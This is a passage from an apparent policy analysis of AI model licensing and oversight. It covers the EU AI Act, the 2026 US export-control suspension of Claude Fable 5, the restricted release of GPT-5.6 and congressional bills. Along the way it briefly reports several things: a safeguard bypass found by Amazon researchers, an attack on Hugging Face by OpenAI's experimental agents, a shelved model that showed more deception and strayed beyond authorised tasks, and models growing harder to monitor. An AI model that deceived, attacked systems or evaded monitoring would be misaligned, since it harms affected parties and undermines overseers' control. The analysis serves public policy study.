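More than half of a sample from the federal database of clinical trials broke the reporting rules, and officials were unwilling to fine anyone. This suggests that a legal duty to file achieves little unless somebody enforces it. Making customers check the register would only partly solve this problem for AI models. A customer's lawyers may act when an agency is reluctant to, but they can confirm only that a model has an entry, not whether the developer left a worrying test result out of the confidential part.

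The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, is a more demanding kind of register. According to McKernon and colleagues, laboratories must report which substances they handle, who has access and how they secure them. Inspectors check this information, and the government runs background checks on key people. Under a similar AI register, inspectors could visit a developer to compare its filing with its test records and see who could copy the model's weights.

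That would need expert staff and cost far more than the light register in the American proposals. It would also bring registration closer to licensing, since there is little point in inspecting a laboratory or developer if the government cannot act when one fails.

### When the official has no power to act

In the earlier example, a company finds in May that its model gives real help towards a biological weapon. Under the design in *AI Model Registries*, it must file its test results before releasing the model in June. The design has no waiting period, so the company could file in the morning and release the model that afternoon.

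Even if an official read the filing at once, the model would not have to meet any safety standard. The official could only warn others or look for another law that applied. Hadfield and colleagues point out that existing laws already prohibit many of the worst things people might do with a model. But those laws mostly apply to the person who misuses the model, for example to build a weapon, and releasing the model may not break any of them.

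The register would still help legislators write a better law, and its staff would learn how to assess models, which is a good reason to create one early, especially if dangerous abilities develop gradually. But the register would not help with the June release unless officials also had a power such as Hadfield's suspension. A Chinese official could withhold the filing and keep the service from the public, but the standard test questions might never reveal the danger.

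## The European Union's AI Act

Chinese officials can keep an AI service from the public by refusing its filing. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, gives outside bodies similar power over only a few types of AI, which do not include the most capable general-purpose models.

The Act sorts AI by risk and uses a different tool for each category, as the *AI Act* overview from the European Commission, the EU's executive, explains. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the digital omnibus, amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk AI.

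| Category | Example | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Scoring people's social behaviour | Nobody may sell or use them | February 2025, with one ban added in December 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Software that sorts CVs | Conformity assessment and registration before sale | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk parts of regulated products | AI in robot-assisted surgery | Conformity assessment under the product's own law | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |
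| AI that might deceive people | Chatbots and deepfakes | Disclosure | August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | The model behind a chatbot | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content | August 2025 |
| General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The most advanced models | All of the above, plus notification, testing, risk reduction and incident reports | August 2025 |

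The Act sets no requirements for AI systems outside these categories. The European Commission cites an estimate, made while it was preparing the law, that 85 per cent of AI systems would fall outside them.

### Labels and bans

Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to make their chatbots tell users that they are talking to AI, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has had to label it. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, gives the example of a shop that must put up a sign because its cameras read customers' expressions to choose which advertisements to show them.

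Disclosure suits this risk much better than a catastrophe, because the person who reads the label is the one who might be deceived, and can respond by distrusting the video or leaving the shop. Fraudsters won't label their fakes, so the Act also requires companies that provide image and video generators to add marks that other software can detect. More than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice for doing this, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

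The newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Even the maker of an ordinary image generator breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the maker has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this.

Companies don't need official approval to release an image generator in the EU, but releasing one without reasonable safeguards is illegal, even if their own policies allow it. New York's legislature wanted a similar rule for catastrophic risks, but the governor had it removed.

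### A hiring system assessed by its own maker

A company in Dublin that planned to launch software in 2028 to rank job applicants by their CVs would have to take the following steps.

1. **Decide whether the software is high-risk.** Employment is one of eight sensitive areas that the Act lists. A company can conclude that a product in one of these areas is not high-risk, for example because it does only a narrow clerical task. But software that profiles people, as a CV ranker does, cannot use this exemption.
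2. **Build the software to the Act's requirements.** These cover risk management, the quality of the training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The company also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.
3. **Check its own work.** artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* lists three checks. The company verifies that its quality management system meets the rules, examines its technical documents to decide whether the software complies, and confirms that it really developed and will monitor the software as the documents describe.
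4. **Declare that the software complies.** The company signs a declaration, adds the CE mark that appears on many European products, and enters the software in an EU database. It can then start selling.
5. **Watch the software after sale.** The company must report serious incidents and repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the software. It can avoid a repeat for software that keeps learning if it planned and documented the changes beforehand, much as the FDA allows for medical devices.

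The company must determine for itself that the software complies with the law before selling it. No official reads the documents before the sale, but a national authority can ask for them later and order the company to fix or withdraw the software.

New York City's rules for hiring software allow any audit result. The EU's rules are stricter, since software that fails the requirements is illegal to sell. But the Act does not specify, for example, how far women's selection rate may fall below men's. European standards bodies are supposed to supply more detail in *harmonised standards*, and a company that follows them will be presumed to comply. Until those standards are available, the company has to decide what is good enough, and it loses money if it decides that its own software is not.

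The database partly solves the problem of null compliance, in which nobody can tell a lawful exemption from a violation. A company that claims its product is exempt must still register it and write down its reasons. The original Act would have included a summary of those reasons in the public entry, but the omnibus removed it. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment. The database also won't reveal a company that never registers.

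### When an outside body has to check

A *notified body* is an organisation, usually a private company, that a national authority has designated to assess products. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, most high-risk uses do not involve one. Makers of AI for hiring, education, credit scoring and several other areas assess their own systems.

The main exception is biometric AI, such as software that recognises faces at a distance or infers emotions. Its maker may choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. If the customer is a police or immigration authority, a public supervisor acts as the notified body, which is about as close as the Act comes to ordinary licensing.

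AI in a regulated product is assessed under the procedure for that product. If a medical device already needs assessment by a notified body, that body will also check the AI, but adding AI does not by itself make a notified body's assessment mandatory.

According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the company's quality management system and technical documents, then monitors the company afterwards. It can also run its own tests if it finds the company's tests unconvincing. Where the law requires the body's certificate, it is in effect a licence issued by a private firm.

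The omnibus made the Commission responsible for some of these assessments, though the Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies. One rather odd result is that if OpenAI sold an emotion-recognition system built on its own model, the system might need a certificate before sale, but the far more capable underlying model would not.

The Act limits outside assessment because certifiers had little experience of AI beyond product safety when it was written. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other self-assessed areas, but must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies could handle the extra work.

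Outside assessment can also fail badly. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold hundreds of thousands of breast implants, many filled with cheap industrial silicone. PIP had the required certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. Over about ten years, TÜV Rheinland's inspectors visited the company eight times, always with notice, and never examined its business records or had the implants inspected. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that unusually many implants were rupturing.

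The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, though they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. That year, legislators added a requirement for surprise inspections to the medical device rules. The AI Act requires regular audits but not surprise audits, and a maker can usually choose its notified body, as developers in Illinois can choose their auditor. The PIP case is still a weak argument for self-assessment, because a dishonest company that assesses itself doesn't have to hide evidence from an inspector.

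### What the digital omnibus postponed

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but much of what companies needed to comply was not ready. In the omnibus's preamble, the European Union blames late standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. Lawmakers therefore postponed the rules by 16 months for high-risk uses and by a year for AI in regulated products.

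Some notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can check the AI in those products for now, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Member states were also slow to put national authorities in place. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高, only eight of the 27 had given the Commission their contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

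Many products will be exempt from the rules for longer. If a company starts selling its hiring software before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, although few software companies can leave a product unchanged for long. If public authorities use the software, its maker has to comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

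Critics of licensing frontier AI argue that it would depend on tests and institutions that do not exist. The delay to the high-risk rules gives this argument some support, since Europe could not prepare on time even for a system in which most companies check themselves. But those rules cover uses as different as exam marking and credit scoring, and each area needs its own standards. A licence limited to a few models and catastrophic dangers would need far fewer tests, though probably harder ones.

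### A general-purpose model above the threshold

The omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission defines systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold.

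Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The notice can therefore arrive while the model is still in training, whereas the American proposals for a register mostly would not require registration until release. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument.

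The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. This power is a sensible response to the falling cost of training, but it only helps if someone notices the dangerous model. The Commission must publish a list of the models in this category.

The developer of such a model must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model from theft. The systemic risks include help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

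In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary *Code of Practice*, drafted by independent experts, that explains how to meet these duties. A developer that signs it writes a safety framework, decides what level of risk it will accept, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. It must also send an initial report on any serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. According to the Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed. Those that haven't can comply in their own way.

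In the earlier example, a company finds in May that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. In Europe, that company would probably have notified the Commission months earlier. The Act would also require it to reduce the danger, whatever it had promised, whereas California's SB 53 would only require it to follow its own framework.

However, the company can release the model in June without the Commission's agreement if it decides that its safeguards are good enough. The EU does not require approval before the release of a general-purpose model, even when the law treats the model's risks as systemic.

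The Commission can intervene before a disaster happens. It can demand documents, get access to the model and test it. If its tests raise serious concern, it can ask the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*). The Act calls these "requests", but a developer that refuses one risks a fine.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. This makes the Commission's requests much harder to ignore. But the Commission has to find the problem and act on it, and the model can stay on sale in the meantime.

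Withdrawal also has limits, since it would not reach downloaded copies of a model or stop people outside Europe from using it.

### The first months of enforcement

Developers of general-purpose models have had to comply since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

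The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental agents had happened only weeks before. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Code asks for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, so it looks better suited to this kind of incident than California's definition. OpenAI might reply that it had not put the experimental models on the market.

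The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

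The publicly known enforcement so far consists of questions. This is partly deliberate, since the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Discussion may well fix an honest mistake faster than a legal case would, but it is less reassuring if a developer and the AI Office disagree about whether a model already on sale is safe.

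### Why the Act requires no approval for these models

One reason is that, for most goods, such as toys and machines, European product law makes the manufacturer responsible for compliance and officials check afterwards. But the EU requires official approval for medicines and new types of car, so this tradition cannot by itself explain why a model with systemic risk does not need approval.

Politics and timing probably mattered more. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021 as a law about particular uses of AI, and legislators added most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Late in the negotiations, the French, German and Italian governments opposed "untested" rules for the developers of these models and preferred codes of conduct, because they worried about holding back European companies. The final Act went further than they wanted, but it relies on a code to fill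 in the details until standards exist.

The lack of agreed tests gives some support to the argument about untested rules, but it is a less convincing reason to give officials no say before release. The Act already expects developers to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and they must use the same imperfect tests.

Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were among those who signed an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to verify claims about computation and test results, and to use its full powers if necessary, including fines and removal from the market.

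In Uuk's summary, even these critics do not ask for approval before every release. They want the EU to use the powers it has. That is a reasonable place to start, because an agency that cannot check a developer's test results could not make a sound licensing decision either. Checking those results will require expert staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect. That is a small fraction of the staff the FAA has for certifying aircraft.

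## The American suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The European Commission can force a dangerous general-purpose model off the market, but its only public action so far has been to ask developers questions. The United States has no equivalent law, and on 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any intention to license AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law against two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company shut both down worldwide.

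### The order of 2 June

In April, Anthropic had previewed Claude Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms so that they could repair their own systems. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with models of this kind.

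The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models scored high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The company and the government would choose these partners together.

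The White House had withdrawn a draft of the order in May. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that the original draft asked for access up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had already signed testing agreements in 2024 with a Commerce Department office, which had been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) by the time of the order.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But another clause preserves the powers that agencies already had by law, including the Commerce Department's power to license exports. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form".

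The classified test also covers only cyberattacks. A model that gave an amateur real help in making a biological weapon would not count as a covered model unless it was also good at hacking.

### From release to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards.

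Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day.

On 12 June officials pressed Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an Anthropic source as saying the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5.21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic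 warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

The shutdown took less than five hours, which shows how quickly a government can recall a model whose weights have not been released.

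### What the government and Anthropic said

Lutnick's letter gave a partial reason. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in Dawn, says officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. But the letter did not explain what those services might do with them.

The fullest public defence came from David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI czar. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had prioritised keeping its consumer product on sale over safety. He said the company refused to fix or withdraw the model, so the government reluctantly imposed the controls.

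In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI, another part of the department, was responsible for assessments (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws. It later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most worrying result.

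If that is right, the shutdown prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used one of the other models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. However, it covers only the examples in the report, and officials may have worried that attackers could extend the technique, or had evidence they could not publish.

Both accounts of Anthropic's refusal may be accurate. Sacks said the company would not fix the bypass, and the company said it had 90 minutes and few details. Anthropic also believed that no developer could make a model completely resistant to such bypasses. If the government wanted a guarantee that nobody would ever bypass the safeguards, Anthropic could not have given one.

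Anthropic and the administration also had a history of distrust. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

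So Amazon's report may have prompted the controls without being the only reason for them. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the decision, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out. Without a published assessment, nobody outside the government can tell how much the danger and the dispute each contributed.

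### The new safeguard and the end of the controls

Anthropic's engineers went to Washington, and two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. It was less protected than Fable 5, but the government knew exactly who would be using it. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic adds that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI's judgement applied to the old safeguards too, it is unclear what standard they had failed to meet.

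Anthropic also made four commitments:

- to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards;
- to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Lutnick wrote in a letter of 26 June that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. That goes well beyond repairing one fault. A company negotiating to get its main product back on sale is in a weak position to refuse such requests.

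The most useful result may be a proposed measure of how serious a bypass is. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, wants to score each bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it leaves the attacker, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first criterion. The company points out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act, which was the main problem on 12 June.

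### Whether using a model is an export

If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, American export law can treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

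Rozenshtein thought this gave the government a plausible legal basis, but noted that export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted that existing law covered it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Fable's users see its answers but never its weights or source code, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic has released the technology to them. Lutnick's letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, yet restricted foreign nationals from all countries. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

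### Comparison with approval under a statute

The directive required a licence in the ordinary sense, because giving a foreigner access was illegal until the government agreed. But it lacked most of the features that make drug approval predictable.

| | FDA approval of a drug | Suspension of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials decide | Before sale | Three days after release |
| Standard | The law requires proof of safety and "substantial evidence" of effectiveness | None published |
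| Reasons | The agency tells the company what is wrong with its application | A general risk of foreign military use |
| Expert review | Agency scientists examine the required trials | Kessler referred to CAISI's role, without details |
| Challenge | The company can ask for a hearing and then go to court | Private talks, a licence application or a lawsuit |

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for much of this missing information. In their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what technical evidence the department had, whether other public models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

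The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than formal licensing. It opposes an "FDA for AI", which it expects would favour large companies and punish politically unpopular ones, but argues that a regulator created by Congress would at least have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and hear appeals. Under the informal system, Cato argues, a president who dislikes a company only needs to find a legal tool to use against it.

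I find the comparison with formal licensing persuasive, but Cato is less convincing when it treats the suspension as a product of the June order. Officials had not yet designed the voluntary framework, and the power to suspend came from older export law. Cato also predicts retaliation against companies that avoid the voluntary tests, but Anthropic had let the government test Fable before the launch, and that did not prevent the suspension.

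But Kessler's testimony supports Cato's wider point. He told Congress that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

The best defence of the directive is that it was fast. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives an export lawyer's argument that officials who fear foreigners are gaining access to a dangerous ability should cut off that access first and judge the technical merits later. If the bypass had been as serious as Sacks said, waiting months for a public rule would have been reckless. A wrongful two-week suspension is also much easier to reverse than a successful attack on a bank or power grid.

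That is a good argument for an emergency power, but it justifies secrecy and haste only at the start. Officials could have acted on 12 June and explained their evidence and conditions within a few days, in private to a court or a committee of Congress if necessary. An unjustified suspension would also do harm. More than 170 technology executives warned in an open letter that the controls deprived defenders of their strongest security tools, according to DW.

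Anthropic itself said on the day of the shutdown that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein likewise concluded that Congress would have to set the standards, which several later bills try to do.

### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

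OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it gave the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. CAISI ran more tests, OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions, and the model went on general release on 9 July.

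When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had given OpenAI permission, a White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted". This seems legally correct, since OpenAI had received a request and not a directive. But a week earlier, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The government had also just shut down the best models of OpenAI's main rival, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

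The delay to general release was only 13 days. A review that short can be worthwhile even if the tests miss most dangerous models, so the lost time is a weaker objection than the lack of any rule from which the next developer could know what to expect.

### What became of the voluntary framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that it did not release the document, the measures it would use or the date when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished in September. There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on them. That reason applies much less to the procedure, such as who decides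 and how a company can object.

At the end of September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that the companies had since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

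The testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although it is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. A technical assessment was the main thing that could have shown whether the action against Fable was about safety or politics, and it would be less reassuring coming from people who answered to the White House.

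### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September OpenAI itself stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (Reuters, September 2026) says that the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

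A company can evidently shelve a product for safety reasons without an official telling it to. Unlike the Commerce Department in June, OpenAI could also study the model for as long as it liked before anyone depended on it, and could shelve it without cutting off any customers.

The government's test under the June order might not have caught the problem, because it measures skill at cyberattacks, and a deceptive model is not necessarily especially good at them. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what the results meant, as it had before releasing GPT-6 Astra earlier that month.

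## Bills in Congress that would let the government block a model

The Commerce Department had to use export law to suspend Claude Fable 5 because Congress had never decided when the government may stop an AI model. Members of both parties have been trying to settle that question since 2025. As of early December 2026, none of their main proposals has become law, and two exist only as an outline or as terms aides described to reporters.

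| Proposal | Who is covered | Who judges safety | What could stop a release | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (September 2025) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The Energy Department tests models but sets no pass mark | Failure to take part in the tests | No clause overriding it |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers and private verifiers | The threat of fines of up to $1 million a day | Overrides laws on developing models for three years |
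| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for the biggest | Developers, and licensed private verifiers for the biggest | An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | Overrides laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft (September 2026) | Developers of the most advanced models | Still in dispute | A government decision to block the model | Overrides it |
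| Cantwell framework (October 2026) | Models that could cause catastrophic harm | Independent auditors, using federal standards | Lack of a successful audit | Not among its six principles |

### Permission for every model or a power to block one

Under general approval, the developer has to prove that each covered model is safe enough to release. Under a power to block, developers can release a model unless an official finds it too dangerous, so the burden of proof is on the government.

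The two rules should lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but they can lead to different ones when it is inconclusive. Suppose a hundred models get mixed results in tests of whether they would help with biological weapons, and the best estimate is that each has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. An agency that has to be convinced a model is safe would block all of them, while one that has to be convinced a model is dangerous might allow them all.

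At the earlier figures of $1 trillion for a catastrophe and $20 billion for the value of a safe model, withholding all hundred would prevent about $5 trillion in harm and lose $1.9 trillion in benefits, so general approval would be much better. But if the chance is only 1 per cent, withholding them would prevent $1 trillion in harm and lose almost $2 trillion in benefits, so the power to block would be better. In practice an agency would usually ask for more tests instead of refusing for good, so approval would cost less than this.

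The burden of proof also affects how much evidence developers produce. Requiring approval encourages them to test more, as it does with drugs, but if the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, a developer has little reason to run another test that might supply the proof.

An understaffed agency also delays safe models if they need its approval, and misses dangerous ones if they don't. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem about a proposed framework that would require the Commerce Department's testing centre to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the centre missed its deadline, so the evaluation would matter only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The 1938 drug law had a similar deadline, but it let the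 FDA reject a drug.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill: a compulsory test with no pass mark

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licensing AI developers in 2023. Their later bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), focuses more on gathering evidence. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over a model's code, training data and weights. Anyone who released a covered model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

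The department would run classified tests, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and give the developer a formal report on the risks. But the bill sets no standard that a model has to meet, so a developer that had cooperated could release its model even if the model did badly.

The bill is also unclear about timing. It forbids developers that are not taking part from releasing a model, but it does not specify whether taking part includes waiting for the tests to finish. If developers must wait, a slow department could hold up a model indefinitely, since the bill sets no deadline for the tests and no procedure for appeal. If they don't have to wait, a developer could hand over its model and release it the same day.

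The programme is meant to help Congress write a better law. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to use the test results to recommend permanent rules, which could include licensing. The Secretary would also have to develop options, up to nationalisation, for controlling artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

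This is a sensible way to deal with the lack of agreed tests, and it is much closer to what Carpenter and Ezell recommend than an immediate licence would be. It does much less to protect against a dangerous model that appears while officials are still learning.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026, eight days before the suspension of Fable. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would make large developers publish safety frameworks similar to those California requires. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, they would also have to publish safety reports before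 releasing new models and report accidents to the Commerce Department's testing centre.

In July they and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. It has three tiers of duties, each adding to the one below.

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each model by the day of release and report serious incidents within 72 hours.
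- **Large developers** also have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an outside auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department.
- **Very large developers** have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They must also hire a government-licensed *independent verification organisation* to assess their safeguards.

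Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, argues that tying the rules to spending confines them to a handful of companies and spares startups (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office).

The register would hold much less information than the one McKernon and colleagues designed. Companies would file their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but no technical details about their models. A large developer could not lawfully build or run a frontier model without a current filing, but officials would have no power to reject a complete filing.

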